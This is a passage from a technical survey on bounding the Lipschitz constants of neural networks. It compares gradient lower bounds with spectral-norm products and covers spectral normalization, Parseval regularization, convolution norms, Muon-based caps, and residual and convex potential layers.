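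The width condition is severe, though. For ten hidden layers, it requires at least 109,000 times as many units per layer as there are inputs, or about 85 million per layer for an MNIST image. Ten square layers do not come close to meeting it, and for them the figure of 33,000 is still an upper bound.

Earlier results from Geuchen and colleagues apply to narrower networks but leave a larger gap for deep ones. With one hidden layer, the true constant is of order $\sqrt d$ for any width and any biases, and with high probability it is at least $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$. If the hidden layer is square, the product of the hidden and output layers' norms is about $2.83\sqrt d$, which is then at most about 16 times the true constant. If the hidden layer's width $N$ grows while $d$ stays fixed, the product grows like $\sqrt N$, while the true constant stays of order $\sqrt d$.

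For deeper networks with $N > d+2$, they bound the expected constant by

$$C\,(2\sqrt2)^L\sqrt{L\,\ln\!\Big(\tfrac{eN}{d+1}\Big)}\,\sqrt d.$$

Their lower bound is $\sqrt d/4$, which holds with high probability for symmetric biases and widths of at least a constant times $dL^2$. The upper bound grows by a factor of 2.83 per layer because its proof multiplies the spectral norms of the hidden layers. Dirksen and colleagues replace this exponential growth with a term proportional to $\sqrt L$ for biases drawn from a fixed symmetric distribution such as the normal.

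### What training does to the two bounds

Khromov and Singh tracked the gradient lower bound and the product bound while training networks with one hidden layer and no biases on MNIST1D, which has 4,000 training examples of 40 numbers each. With 256 hidden units, training multiplied the gradient lower bound by 63 and the product bound by 66. With 65,536 units, it multiplied them by 40 and 10, respectively.

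They describe the two bounds as drifting apart, and the difference between them does widen, but these factors imply that the ratio hardly changed in the narrower network and fell to a quarter of its initial value in the wider one. Training such shallow networks can therefore sharply increase the true constant without making the product looser.

Later in training, the bounds roughly follow power laws. An exponent of 0.5, for example, means that doubling the training time multiplies the bound by $2^{0.5}$, or about 1.4. Khromov and Singh also fitted exponents for depth, using networks with up to five hidden layers of 64 units, and for the size of the training set. The last column shows the difference between the two exponents, which is the exponent for the ratio $U/G$.

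| What increases | Network and data | Product bound | Gradient lower bound | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training time | 256 hidden units, MNIST1D, cross-entropy loss | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.13 |
| Training time | The same, squared-error loss | 0.80 | 0.62 | 0.18 |
| Training time | Five-layer convolutional network, CIFAR-10 | 0.22 | 0.29 | −0.07 |
| Training time | ResNet50, ImageNet | 7.32 | 0.49 | 6.83 |
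| Depth, after training | 64 units per layer, MNIST1D | 3.33 | 2.03 | 1.30 |
| Depth, before training | The same | 0.30 | −2.52 | 2.82 |
| Training examples | 256 hidden units, MNIST1D | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.16 |

The two losses give similar exponents. Larger weights can keep lowering cross-entropy, the usual loss for classifiers, even after the network classifies every training example correctly. The bounds also grew under squared error, which lacks this effect, so the effect can't fully explain the growth.

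Depth widens the gap both before and after training. Before training, the gradient lower bound falls steeply as layers are added, while the product hardly changes. In the theorems above, the gradient at a point does not shrink with depth, so these networks presumably started with smaller weights than the theorems assume. After training, both bounds rise with depth, but the product rises faster. Five networks are too few to establish a power law, but they show that a trend seen at initialization can reverse after training.

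### Width

More units do not always mean a steeper network. Khromov and Singh trained five-layer convolutional networks of increasing width on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training images. For one set of runs the gradient lower bounds were:

| Width | 5 | 7 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient lower bound | 148 | 634 | 756 | 172 | 124 | 106 |

The peak lies near the width, between 11 and 12, at which the network has about as many parameters as there are training images. A network of that size has barely enough capacity to fit every image. Khromov and Singh explain the peak by arguing that the function it learns has to bend sharply to do so, whereas a wider network can fit the same images smoothly. On CIFAR-100, a similar collection that they grouped into 20 classes, the product, the gradient lower bound and the error on test images all rose and fell in this way.

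The agreement is incomplete. For fully connected networks on MNIST1D, the product bound and the test loss both seemed to rise again at the largest widths.

### ResNet50

Khromov and Singh found the gap of about 40 orders of magnitude in ResNet50, which they trained on ImageNet three times, for 90 passes each. They computed the gradient lower bound on 200,000 training images. The layer-by-layer product was already of order $10^{27}$ before training. The fitted exponents imply that it grew by a factor of about 20 between passes 60 and 90, while the gradient lower bound grew by a factor of only about 1.2.

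ResNet50 has batch normalization layers and residual blocks, which a plain ReLU network lacks, and the total depends on how the calculation treats them. Each batch normalization layer rescales the features and contributes another factor to the product. Each residual block adds its input to the output of the layers inside it, so it counts as 1 plus the Lipschitz constant of those layers. We therefore cannot infer from the 40 orders of magnitude how loose the product would be for a plain network of the same depth.

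Khromov and Singh could not run the same comparison for a vision transformer, because standard attention layers have no finite Lipschitz constant over unbounded inputs. They reported only the gradient lower bound for it.

### Which bound follows the network

A ratio of $10^{40}$ could in principle come from a sample that missed the steepest inputs. As one of several checks for this, Khromov and Singh computed ResNet18's Jacobian norm at every ImageNet training image and compared the maximum with those from smaller samples. Random subsets of 200,000 images gave a maximum of 249 on average, about 11% below the full-set maximum. Subsets of 50,000 gave 221, about 21% below. Smaller samples save a lot of computation, since a full pass takes almost as much as training the network once.

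They also moved CIFAR-10 images by up to 0.5 in the direction of an adversarial attack. The largest Jacobian norm rose from 634 to 658 at width 7 and fell from 756 to 739 at width 10. This is weaker evidence than it may seem, because such attacks are usually designed to raise the classification error, and the inputs that do so need not be the steepest ones nearby.

In the toy problem with points in a square, extending the search beyond the data to a square with sides twice as long did not change the largest Jacobian norm found.

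Khromov and Singh conclude that the gradient lower bound tracks the network's behaviour on and near the data more closely than the product of spectral norms does. In one experiment, they trained the 256-unit network on MNIST1D with a penalty on the gradient lower bound, recomputed at every pass through the data. The test loss improved, but the product bound hardly changed. A network can therefore become smoother on and near its data without a visible change in the product bound.

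## Spectral normalization, Parseval regularization and other controls on weights

To lower the product bound itself, training has to act on the weight matrices, whereas Khromov and Singh's penalty acted on the gradients at the data. Some methods only push each layer's spectral norm towards a target, so the product is unknown until training ends. Others impose a limit at every step, so the designer knows a bound on the product in advance. Constraining the weight matrices does not limit the other layers, and batch normalization in particular can undo the constraint by rescaling the features.

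### Penalties on large norms

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, try to keep the rows of every hidden weight matrix orthonormal, meaning that each row has length 1 and is perpendicular to the others. All singular values of such a matrix equal 1. The method, called Parseval regularization, starts from the penalty

$$R(W) = \frac{\beta}{2}\,\|W^\top W - I\|^2,$$

where the norm is the root of the sum of squared entries. Up to a constant, the penalty equals $\frac{\beta}{2}\sum_i(\sigma_i^2-1)^2$, where the $\sigma_i$ are the singular values of $W$.

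Minimizing this penalty fully after each training step would take too much computation, and it could move the weights far from where the training step had put them. Cisse and colleagues therefore take a single step on it after each ordinary update:

$$W \leftarrow (1+\beta)W - \beta\,WW^\top W.$$

This changes each singular value from $\sigma$ to $\sigma + \beta\sigma(1-\sigma^2)$. Values somewhat above 1 fall, values between 0 and 1 rise, and a value of exactly 1 stays where it is. (The step uses half the exact gradient of the penalty, which only changes the scale of $\beta$.)

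The pull towards 1 is weak. Near 1, each step removes a fraction $2\beta$ of the remaining deviation. With $\beta = 0.0003$, which Cisse and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, halving a deviation takes about 1,150 steps, or three passes through the training images, and the training loss can push the singular value away in the meantime. In a fully connected network, Cisse and colleagues updated only a random 30% of the rows at each step, and the singular values still ended up tightly concentrated around 1. But a singular value can still end at 1.05, so Parseval regularization encourages a bound but doesn't guarantee it. The last layer gets ordinary weight decay instead, which shrinks all its weights by a small fraction at every step.

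Weight normalization takes the simpler approach of fixing the length of each row, but this is not enough to control the spectral norm. For example, a matrix with 100 identical rows of length 1 stretches a vector parallel to those rows by a factor of 10.

Cisse and colleagues tested the orthogonality constraint on a 28-layer image classifier. On clean CIFAR-10 images, the constrained network reached 95.8% accuracy, against 95.6% for a standard network. Under a fast one-step attack with perturbations whose norm was about 1% of the image's, the constrained network was more accurate, at 78.8% against 76.6%. With perturbations of about 2.2%, it was less accurate, at 61.4% against 67.2%. These accuracies were measured under one weak attack, so they aren't robustness guarantees for either network.

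Yoshida and Miyato (2017), in *Spectral Norm Regularization for Improving the Generalizability of Deep Learning*, penalize only the largest singular value $\sigma_1$ of each layer. Let $v_1$ be the unit vector that $W$ stretches most and $u_1$ the direction of its output. A penalty of $\frac{\lambda}{2}\sigma_1^2$ has gradient $\lambda\sigma_1u_1v_1^\top$, which leads to the update that Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) give in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*:

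$$W \leftarrow W - \lambda\,\sigma_1 u_1 v_1^\top.$$

The update multiplies $\sigma_1$ by $1-\lambda$ and leaves the other singular values unchanged. Yoshida and Miyato found that the penalty reduces the spectral norms and improves accuracy on new data, but it doesn't set an upper limit on the norms. If the training loss raises $\sigma_1$ by 0.01 at every step and $\lambda$ is 0.001, the two effects balance at $\sigma_1 = 10$. If the loss raises $\sigma_1$ faster, the balance point is higher, and we can't know that rate in advance.

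### Limits at every step

Miyato, Kataoka and colleagues (2018), in *Spectral Normalization for Generative Adversarial Networks*, divide each weight matrix by its spectral norm. They developed the method for generative adversarial networks, which train a generator of images against a discriminator that learns to tell those images from real ones. Training is more stable if the discriminator's output cannot change too fast as its input changes.

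For every layer, spectral normalization stores an unconstrained matrix $W$ and a unit vector $u$. Each training step then does the following:

1. Run one round of power iteration, setting $v = W^\top u/\|W^\top u\|$ and then $u = Wv/\|Wv\|$.
2. Estimate the spectral norm as $\hat\sigma = u^\top W v$.
3. Run the network with $W/\hat\sigma$ in place of $W$.
4. Update $W$ with the gradient of the loss, including the effect of $W$ on $\hat\sigma$.

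If $\hat\sigma$ is exact, every linear layer has norm 1, so with ReLU activations the product bound is 1. One round of power iteration is usually enough because $W$ changes little between steps, so the stored $u$ is already close to the top left singular vector $u_1$. Differentiating through $\hat\sigma$ also subtracts a multiple of $u_1v_1^\top$ from the gradient, which tends to keep the layer from becoming sensitive in just one direction.

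Gouk, Frank and colleagues (2018), in *Regularisation of Neural Networks by Enforcing Lipschitz Continuity*, use projected gradient steps to keep each layer's norm below a value that the user chooses, according to the summary in *MaxGain* (2018). A simple way to enforce a limit $c$ is to take an ordinary training step and then multiply $W$ by $c/\|W\|$ if its norm exceeds $c$. With $c = 1$, this rule leaves a layer of norm 0.4 unchanged, whereas spectral normalization would scale it up to 1.

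Gouk and colleagues emphasize two other ways of measuring distance, for which the norm of a matrix can be computed without iteration. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the norm of $W$ is its largest row sum of absolute values. If distance means the sum of absolute changes, the norm is the largest such column sum. The limit on the norm therefore holds apart from rounding error. The resulting certificate uses the same measure of distance, so in the first case it covers a maximum change per pixel instead of a Euclidean radius.

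Spectral normalization and projection both guarantee a bound at the end of training if the computed norm is never smaller than the true one. Runkel, Etmann and colleagues (2021) note in *Depthwise Separable Convolutions Allow for Fast and Memory-Efficient Spectral Normalization* that dividing a layer's weights by an overestimate of their norm still leaves the layer with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1.

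### How power iteration underestimates a norm

Power iteration can only underestimate the norm, since $u^\top Wv$ is the stretch of one unit vector. Reusing the vector from the previous training step can make the error larger. Suppose a layer is $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ and the stored vector is $(1,0)$. If training changes the layer to $\mathrm{diag}(2,3)$, power iteration keeps returning 2, because the vector has no component in the second direction. Dividing the layer by 2 then leaves it with norm 1.5 instead of 1. If the vector's second component is 0.001 instead of 0, the estimate recovers, but that component takes about nine rounds to exceed the first.

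In practice the errors are smaller. Miyato and colleagues found that the norms of their seven convolutional layers mostly stayed within 0.05 of 1, although two layers were off by more than 0.1 early in training. In the language models that Newhouse and colleagues trained with two rounds of power iteration per step, the norms exceeded their limit by around 10%. If each of ten layers exceeded a limit of 1 by 10%, the product of their norms would be 2.59, and a certified radius that assumed a product of 1 would be 2.59 times too large.

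To avoid this error, we can compute a full singular value decomposition of each weight matrix after training. We then use the fast estimate only during training and compute the certificate from the final norms. The final norms also give a valid product bound for networks trained with penalties such as Parseval regularization, which don't set the bound's value in advance.

### The norm of a convolution

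A convolutional layer applies the same small filter at every position of the image. Its kernel has $d_{\text{out}}$ output channels, $d_{\text{in}}$ input channels, height $h$ and width $w$. Miyato and colleagues reshape the kernel into a matrix with $d_{\text{out}}$ rows and $d_{\text{in}}hw$ columns and normalize that matrix by its spectral norm. This is the norm of the map from one image patch to one output position, whereas the layer's Lipschitz constant depends on all positions together.

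A 3 by 3 filter with one channel and all nine weights equal to 1/3 reshapes to a single row with norm 1. But on an image of constant brightness, each output away from the edges is three times the input. On a 32 by 32 image with zeros added around the border, the convolution's true norm is 2.98. A filter with a 1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere has the same reshaped norm, but its convolution leaves the image unchanged and so has norm 1.

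The reshaped norm never exceeds the true one as long as a whole patch fits inside the image. To see this, put the most amplified patch into an otherwise black image. The output at that position alone already reaches the reshaped norm, and the other positions can only add to it. For a limit in the other direction, Cisse and colleagues count how often each input value appears. In a one-dimensional convolution of width $2k+1$, every value appears in at most $2k+1$ patches, so the true norm is at most $\sqrt{2k+1}$ times the reshaped norm. For a two-dimensional filter that moves one pixel at a time, the same count gives

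$$\|W_{\text{reshaped}}\| \;\le\; \|\text{convolution}\| \;\le\; \sqrt{hw}\;\|W_{\text{reshaped}}\|.$$

We can now calculate the bound that spectral normalization guaranteed for Miyato and colleagues' standard discriminator. Each of its four convolutions with 3 by 3 filters may be too steep by a factor of 3. Its three convolutions with 4 by 4 filters move two pixels at a time, so each input value appears in at most four patches and the factor is 2. Even with exact power iteration, the guaranteed bound is therefore $3^4\times2^3 = 648$ instead of 1. Miyato and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the norm depends on stride and padding, but say that the answer will differ only by a predefined constant. The two filters above show that the ratio also depends on the weights, so this constant can only be a maximum. The discrepancy matters little for generating images, but it would invalidate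 a certificate that assumed a bound of 1.

Cisse and colleagues avoid the error by dividing the output of each convolution by $\sqrt{2k+1}$. This makes the bound valid but looser. With the two-dimensional correction, the filter with a single 1 in the centre has a true norm of 1/3, but its bound is still 1. Over ten such layers, the product of the bounds would be too large by a factor of $3^{10}$, about 59,000.

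*Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization* (2018) applies power iteration to the convolution itself, replacing multiplication by $W$ and $W^\top$ with the convolution and its transpose. This estimates the norm of the correct linear map, but the estimate still approaches that norm from below.

For a certified upper bound we can use the Fourier transform, as Szegedy and colleagues did for AlexNet. It works most simply for a circular convolution, where the filter wraps around the edges of the image. Such a convolution multiplies each spatial frequency by its own number, and the largest absolute value among these numbers is exactly its norm. Most networks instead add a border of zeros. Runkel and colleagues handle this case as follows for layers that filter each channel separately:

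1. Place the filter in an array of zeros as large as the image with its border.
2. Take the Fourier transform of the array.
3. Use the largest absolute value in the result as the bound.

This is valid because a convolution with zero padding is the same as surrounding the image with zeros, applying the circular convolution, and cropping the result. Adding zeros does not change the image's length as a vector, and cropping cannot increase the length of the result. For the averaging filter above, the method gives a bound of 3, less than 1% above the true norm of 2.98.

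The argument also applies to ordinary convolutions that mix channels. Each frequency then has a matrix instead of a single number, with a row for every output channel and a column for every input channel. The bound is the largest spectral norm among these matrices, which can be found with a singular value decomposition at each frequency. Runkel and colleagues describe this calculation as quite slow, but for a certificate it only has to be done once, after training. Their own method for separate channels is fast enough to use throughout training. With it, training the image classifier MobileNetV2 on ImageNet took only 2% longer per pass. If the filter moves more than one pixel at a time, the bound remains valid but becomes looser, because it includes outputs that the layer discards.

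### Why limiting the norms does not tighten the product

If ten linear layers alternate between $\mathrm{diag}(1, 0.5)$ and $\mathrm{diag}(0.5, 1)$, every layer has spectral norm 1, so the product bound is 1. But five of the layers halve the first coordinate and the other five halve the second, so the true Lipschitz constant is $(1/2)^5$, or 1/32. Spectral normalization and projection with a limit of 1 both leave these layers unchanged.

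Normalizing a plain ReLU network after training changes neither the looseness of its Lipschitz bound nor any certified radius, because dividing each layer by its norm and adjusting the biases to match only rescales the output scores. A limit on the layer norms can help only if it applies during training, when the weights can adapt to it.

Parseval regularization instead raises each singular value of 0.5 in the ten layers towards 1, so every layer approaches the identity and the true constant approaches the product bound of 1. The largest singular values were already at the limit, so the improvement comes from raising the small ones.

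This reasoning is complete only for square linear layers. Luo and colleagues prove that a matrix with orthonormal rows but fewer rows than columns still has Lipschitz constant 1, although it sends some directions to zero. If the previous layer's output lies only in those directions, the network's output is constant. For example, a first layer could map $x$ to $(x, 0)$, and a second could keep only the second coordinate. Both layers have norm 1, but the network's Lipschitz constant is 0. ReLUs can loosen the bound further, so designers of exactly orthogonal layers usually use other activations.

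Miyato and colleagues object that pushing every singular value to 1 destroys the information in the differences between singular values. Spectral normalization scales all the singular values by the same factor, which preserves their ratios. In the paper's experiments on generating ImageNet images, it gave better results than a penalty that encourages orthonormal weights. A network that can suppress irrelevant directions may well be better at its task, but the layers that suppress them can also make the product bound loose.

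Some evidence suggests that Parseval regularization preserves more directions than ordinary weight decay. Using a fully connected CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer, Cisse and colleagues counted the dimensions needed to capture 99% of the variance in the activations. In the fourth hidden layer, this took 0.5% of the dimensions with weight decay and 56% with Parseval regularization. They did not compare the product bound with the true Lipschitz constant, so we don't know how much tighter the bound became.

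### Weight decay with the Muon optimizer

Newhouse and colleagues found that the choice of optimizer affects how well a weight control works. The Muon optimizer makes each update matrix approximately orthogonal before applying it, so the update's spectral norm is at most the learning rate $\eta$. AdamW, a more widely used optimizer, has no such limit on its updates.

Because of this limit, ordinary weight decay gives a guaranteed bound under Muon. Weight decay with strength $\lambda$ first multiplies the weights by $1-\lambda\eta$, and then the optimizer adds its update, which gives

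$$\|W_{\text{new}}\| \le (1-\lambda\eta)\,\|W\| + \eta.$$

If $\|W\|$ is at most $1/\lambda$, the right-hand side is at most $1/\lambda - \eta + \eta = 1/\lambda$, so the norm cannot grow past $1/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the limit is 10 for any learning rate $\eta$ such that $\lambda\eta$ is at most 1. If the approximate orthogonalization produces singular values above 1, the limit rises in proportion to the largest one.

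### Soft cap, hard cap and hammer

Limiting a matrix's spectral norm only requires shrinking the singular values above the limit, but spectral normalization shrinks all of them. Newhouse and colleagues designed three methods that act mainly on the large ones.

Spectral hard cap applies an approximation of $\sigma \mapsto \min(\sigma_{\max}, \sigma)$ to all singular values at once. The approximation is fixed, so its errors can accumulate late in training, when the learning rate approaches zero.

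Spectral soft cap uses a looser approximation, built from two polynomials. It first replaces each singular value $\sigma$ with $\sigma - \alpha\sigma^3$, then adds $\alpha$ times the cube of the result. Applied to the matrix, the first step is $W - \alpha WW^\top W$, which needs no singular value decomposition. Newhouse and colleagues calculate the smallest $\alpha$ that cancels the greatest possible growth from one Muon update, and prove that the norm then never exceeds $\sigma_{\max}$.

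Spectral hammer finds the largest singular value of a weight matrix and sets it to $\sigma_{\max}$. This does not guarantee that all singular values stay within the limit, because several can rise above it in one update.

The table shows one application of each method to a layer with singular values 1.1, 1.05 and 0.5, where the limit or target is 1. Parseval regularization uses $\beta = 0.0003$. The spectral-norm penalty shrinks the largest singular value by 1%, and weight decay shrinks all three by 1%. Soft cap uses $\alpha = 0.159$, the value required for a Muon learning rate of 0.1 without weight decay.

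| Method | New singular values | Guaranteed limit at the end of training |
|---|---|---|
| Parseval regularization | 1.0999, 1.0500, 0.5001 | No |
| Spectral-norm penalty | 1.089, 1.05, 0.5 | No |
| Spectral normalization | 1, 0.955, 0.455 | Yes, if the norm is not underestimated |
| Projection by scaling | 1, 0.955, 0.455 | Yes, if the norm is not underestimated |
| Weight decay | 1.089, 1.040, 0.495 | With Muon, at $1/\lambda$ |
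| Spectral hard cap | 1, 1, 0.5 | Up to approximation error |
| Spectral soft cap | 1.00, 0.97, 0.498 | With Muon |
| Spectral hammer | 1, 1.05, 0.5 | No |

### The comparison on CIFAR-10

Newhouse and colleagues trained about 1,600 small fully connected networks on CIFAR-10 with different optimizers, weight controls and settings. With both weight decay and spectral normalization, Muon gave a lower loss on held-out images and a lower product bound than AdamW. They plotted only the best run for each range of bounds, so the comparison shows what careful tuning can achieve rather than how a typical run performs.

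Among the methods tried with Muon, spectral normalization, soft cap and hard cap gave the best trade-offs between loss and Lipschitz bound, and only these three came within 1 percentage point of the accuracy of Muon with weight decay. A method that pushes all singular values towards a common value met its norm target but, like the remaining methods, came only within 4 points. This result fits Miyato and colleagues' objection, although one small architecture is not enough evidence to confirm it. Spectral hammer exceeded its target during training but was the most competitive method with AdamW.

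They then compared two networks that both classify about 45% of the test images correctly. The product bound is 15.2 for the network trained with Muon and soft cap, and 7,618.8 for the one trained with AdamW and weight decay. Both bounds use the root mean square norm, which is a vector's Euclidean length divided by the square root of its number of coordinates. The networks take 3,072 input values and output 10 class scores, so multiplying by $\sqrt{10/3072}$ converts the bounds to Euclidean ones of about 0.87 and 435. The second bound is about 500 times the first in either norm.

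The network with the smaller bound stayed more accurate as Newhouse and colleagues increased the size of adversarial perturbations on 2,000 test images. They tested this with attacks and did not compute certified radii. The smaller bound alone cannot explain the result, because dividing all the scores of the AdamW network by 501 would reduce its bound to 15.2 without changing any prediction. The two networks must therefore also differ in their ratio of margin to slope. Newhouse and colleagues did not report gradient lower bounds for them, so we can't tell whether the product is tighter for the network trained with soft cap.

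## Residual blocks

In a network with skip connections, limiting every spectral norm to 1 does not keep the product bound at 1, because the bound can double at every block. A residual block outputs $x + g(x)$, where the branch $g$ is a small network and the skip connection adds the unchanged input. Skip connections make deep networks easier to train because the gradient can bypass a branch that would shrink it.

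### The bound for one block

Moving the input from $x$ to $y$ changes the block's output by $(x-y) + (g(x)-g(y))$. The length of a sum is at most the sum of the lengths, so

$$L(x+g) \le 1 + L(g).$$

Luo and colleagues prove the same rule for any sum of two functions.

At an input where the branch has Jacobian $J$, the block has Jacobian $I + J$, which sends a unit vector $v$ to $v + Jv$. The length of $v + Jv$ reaches the bound $1 + L(g)$ only if $Jv$ has the greatest possible length, $L(g)$, and points in the same direction as $v$. The branch $g(x) = x$ meets both conditions everywhere, and $g(x) = \mathrm{ReLU}(x)$ meets them for positive $x$, so both blocks have a Lipschitz constant of 2.

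For some other branches with constant 1, the bound is still 2 but the block's actual constant is smaller. With $g(x) = -x$, the branch cancels the input, so the block outputs zero and its constant is 0. With $g(x) = -\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, the branch cancels only the positive part, so the block outputs $\min(x, 0)$, which has constant 1. If $g$ rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the block adds a perpendicular vector of equal length to every change in the input, so its constant is $\sqrt2$.

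The sum rule also gives a lower limit. Since $g$ is the block minus the identity, $L(g)$ is at most $L(x+g) + 1$, and a similar argument with the roles exchanged gives

$$|L(g) - 1| \le L(x+g) \le 1 + L(g).$$

A branch with constant 100 therefore gives a block with a constant between 99 and 101, so the skip connection adds almost no looseness. The rule can be arbitrarily loose only when the branch's constant is close to 1, as weight controls tend to make it.

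### Fifty blocks

For fifty residual blocks with 1-Lipschitz branches, multiplying the per-block bounds gives $2^{50}$, or about $1.1\times10^{15}$. This bound is exact if every branch is the identity, an example that Newhouse and colleagues use. If every branch rotates the plane by 90 degrees, the true constant is $(\sqrt2)^{50}$, about 34 million. If the branches alternate between $x$ and $-x/2$, the blocks alternately double and halve their input, so the true constant is 1, but the product of the bounds is $(2 \times 1.5)^{25}$, about 850 billion.

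Multiplying out the Jacobians shows where the excess comes from:

$$(I + J_{50})(I + J_{49})\cdots(I + J_1)$$

has $2^{50}$ terms, one for each way of choosing the skip connection or the branch at every block. With 1-Lipschitz branches, each term has norm at most 1. The bound adds these norms as if every term stretched the same input direction and produced the same output direction.

A simple remedy is to scale each of the $N$ branches by $1/N$. Each block then has a Lipschitz constant of at most $1 + 1/N$, so the product for $N$ blocks is at most $(1 + 1/N)^N$, which is always less than $e \approx 2.72$. For fifty blocks, the bound is about 2.69.

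However, no block can change its input much. Each one multiplies any distance by at least $1 - 1/N$, so fifty blocks together cannot bring two inputs closer than 0.364 times their original distance. A classifier has to ignore many differences between images of the same class, but these blocks cannot remove them, so layers outside the stack must. The same lower limit keeps the bound fairly tight. The true constant is at least 0.364, so the bound of 2.69 exceeds it by a factor of at most 7.4.

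### Weighted averages

Newhouse and colleagues use a weighted average, which they credit to Large and others (2024):

$$\frac{N-1}{N}\,x + \frac1N\,\text{block}(x).$$

The weighted average $\frac{N-1}{N}x + \frac{1}{N}\text{block}(x)$ has a Lipschitz constant of at most $\frac{N-1}{N} + \frac{L(\text{block})}{N}$. If each block is 1-Lipschitz, the bound for the whole network stays at 1 at any depth. If each block has constant $L > 1$, the bound can approach $e^{L-1}$, which is about 8,100 for $L = 10$, so averaging keeps it low only when $L$ is small. Newhouse and colleagues could not train accurate transformers without relaxing the limit on the blocks' constants.

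A 1-Lipschitz weighted average also shrinks any change in the input unless the block returns that change unaltered, so it cannot turn a change without shrinking it. Suppose again that each of fifty blocks rotates the plane by 90 degrees. Each average then turns its input by about 1.2 degrees and shortens it by 2%. After fifty averages, the features have turned by 58 degrees and the true Lipschitz constant has fallen to 0.37, but the bound is still 1.

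### The convex potential layer

Meunier, Delattre and colleagues (2021), in *A Dynamical System Perspective for Lipschitz Neural Networks*, leave the branch at full strength and choose its form so that it always cancels enough of the input. They start from the view that a residual network approximates a differential equation, with depth in the role of time. Two solutions $x_t$ and $z_t$ of $dx/dt = F(x)$ satisfy

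$$\frac{d}{dt}\|x_t - z_t\|^2 = 2\,(x_t - z_t)^\top\big(F(x_t) - F(z_t)\big).$$

If $F = -\nabla f$ for a convex function $f$, the right-hand side is never positive, so two points moving downhill along $F$ never get farther apart.

A network takes finite steps, which can overshoot. For $f(x) = Kx^2/2$, a gradient descent step of size $h$ takes $x$ to $(1 - hK)x$, which is farther from zero than $x$ if $h$ exceeds $2/K$. Meunier and colleagues prove that steps of size up to $2/K$ never move two inputs farther apart, for any convex $f$ whose gradient is $K$-Lipschitz.

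To get a network layer, let $w_i$ be the columns of a matrix $W$ and take

$$f(x) = \tfrac12\sum_i \mathrm{ReLU}(w_i^\top x + b_i)^2, \qquad \nabla f(x) = W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b).$$

The gradient passes through $W^\top$, a ReLU and $W$, so its Lipschitz constant is at most $\|W\|^2$. Taking the largest safe step gives the convex potential layer, or CPL:

$$h(x) = x - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b).$$

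Its Jacobian confirms the bound without the differential equation. As before, write $D$ for the diagonal matrix of ReLU slopes, each between 0 and 1. The Jacobian is

$$I - \frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\,W D W^\top.$$

The matrix $WDW^\top$ is symmetric, with eigenvalues between 0 and $\|W\|^2$. The Jacobian's eigenvalues therefore lie between $-1$ and 1, so its norm is at most 1.

The sum rule bounds the branch by $\frac{2}{\|W\|^2}\cdot\|W\|\cdot\|W\| = 2$ and the block by 3. For ten blocks, it gives $3^{10} = 59{,}049$, while the Jacobian argument gives 1. The difference comes entirely from slope restriction. In one dimension with $W = 1$ and $b = 0$, the layer computes $x - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) = -|x|$, which has Lipschitz constant 1. Replacing the ReLU with an absolute value, whose slope can be $-1$, gives $x - 2|x|$, which has slope 3 for negative $x$.

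When $W$ has a single column and there is no bias, a CPL leaves one side of a plane unchanged and reflects the other side onto it. When $W$ has several perpendicular columns, an active unit whose column has length $s$ multiplies the input's component along that column by $1 - 2s^2/\|W\|^2$. This factor is $-1$ for the longest column, which gives a reflection, and 0 for a column shorter by a factor of $\sqrt2$, which erases the component. A stack of CPLs can therefore have a true Lipschitz constant far below its bound of 1.

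The design prevents a block from increasing the distance between any two inputs. The block's Jacobian must also be symmetric, so a single block cannot rotate its input by 90 degrees, although two successive blocks can do so if each applies a reflection. The branch must use the same matrix for its input and its output, whereas an ordinary branch can learn two. The input and output must also have the same size, so Meunier and colleagues add channels by padding with zeros and reduce the dimension by dropping coordinates, neither of which increases a distance.

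Underestimating the norm can raise the Lipschitz constant more here than in spectral normalization. If the estimate is 5% too low, the step is too large and the steepest slope becomes $1 - 2/0.95^2$, or about $-1.22$. Ten such blocks could have a Lipschitz constant of 7.1, compared with 1.67 for ten linear layers normalized with the same error. Meunier and colleagues run one round of power iteration per training step, but 100 rounds per layer before certification.

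### Flows that rotate or expand

Besides downhill motion, the differential equation can include a term $Ax$ with $A^\top = -A$, which rotates the features and leaves distances unchanged. The ordinary residual step $x + Ax$ does not preserve distances, because $Ax$ is perpendicular to $x$ and adding it makes the vector longer. Meunier and colleagues show that two more careful discretizations produce known types of orthogonal layer.

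*Dynamical systems' based neural networks* (2022) lets some steps expand distances and offsets them with steps that contract distances. If one flow spreads points apart at a rate of at most $K$ for a time $s$, and another draws them together at a rate of at least $\mu$ for a time $t$, the combined factor is at most $e^{Ks - \mu t}$. The pair is therefore 1-Lipschitz if $\mu t \ge Ks$. For example, the expanding step could stretch distances by a factor of up to 1.65 if the contracting step shrinks all distances by at least that factor. The contraction requires a function $f$ that curves upward everywhere, but a ReLU gives a flat region wherever its unit is inactive. The paper therefore considers $\max(x, ax)$, whose slope stays above zero when $0 < a < 1$. The network's steps must also preserve the 1-Lipschitz property of the exact flows.

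### SLL: a separate scale for each unit

A CPL divides every hidden unit's contribution by the same number, $\|W\|^2$. Araujo, Havens and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Algebraic Perspective on Lipschitz Neural Networks*, replace it with a diagonal matrix $T$:

$$h(x) = x - 2\,W T^{-1}\,\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top x + b).$$

Araujo and colleagues prove that this layer is 1-Lipschitz whenever $T - W^\top W$ has no negative eigenvalues. The argument for the CPL also applies here. The Jacobian is $I - 2WT^{-1}DW^\top$, and the condition on $T$ keeps the eigenvalues of $WT^{-1}DW^\top$ between 0 and 1. Setting $T = \|W\|^2 I$ recovers the CPL. They point out that spectral normalization uses the same $T$ in a layer without a skip connection, so the CPL is the residual version of spectral normalization.

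To avoid solving an optimization problem for $T$ at each training step, they use a formula:

$$T_{ii} = \sum_j \big|W^\top W\big|_{ij}\,\frac{q_j}{q_i}.$$

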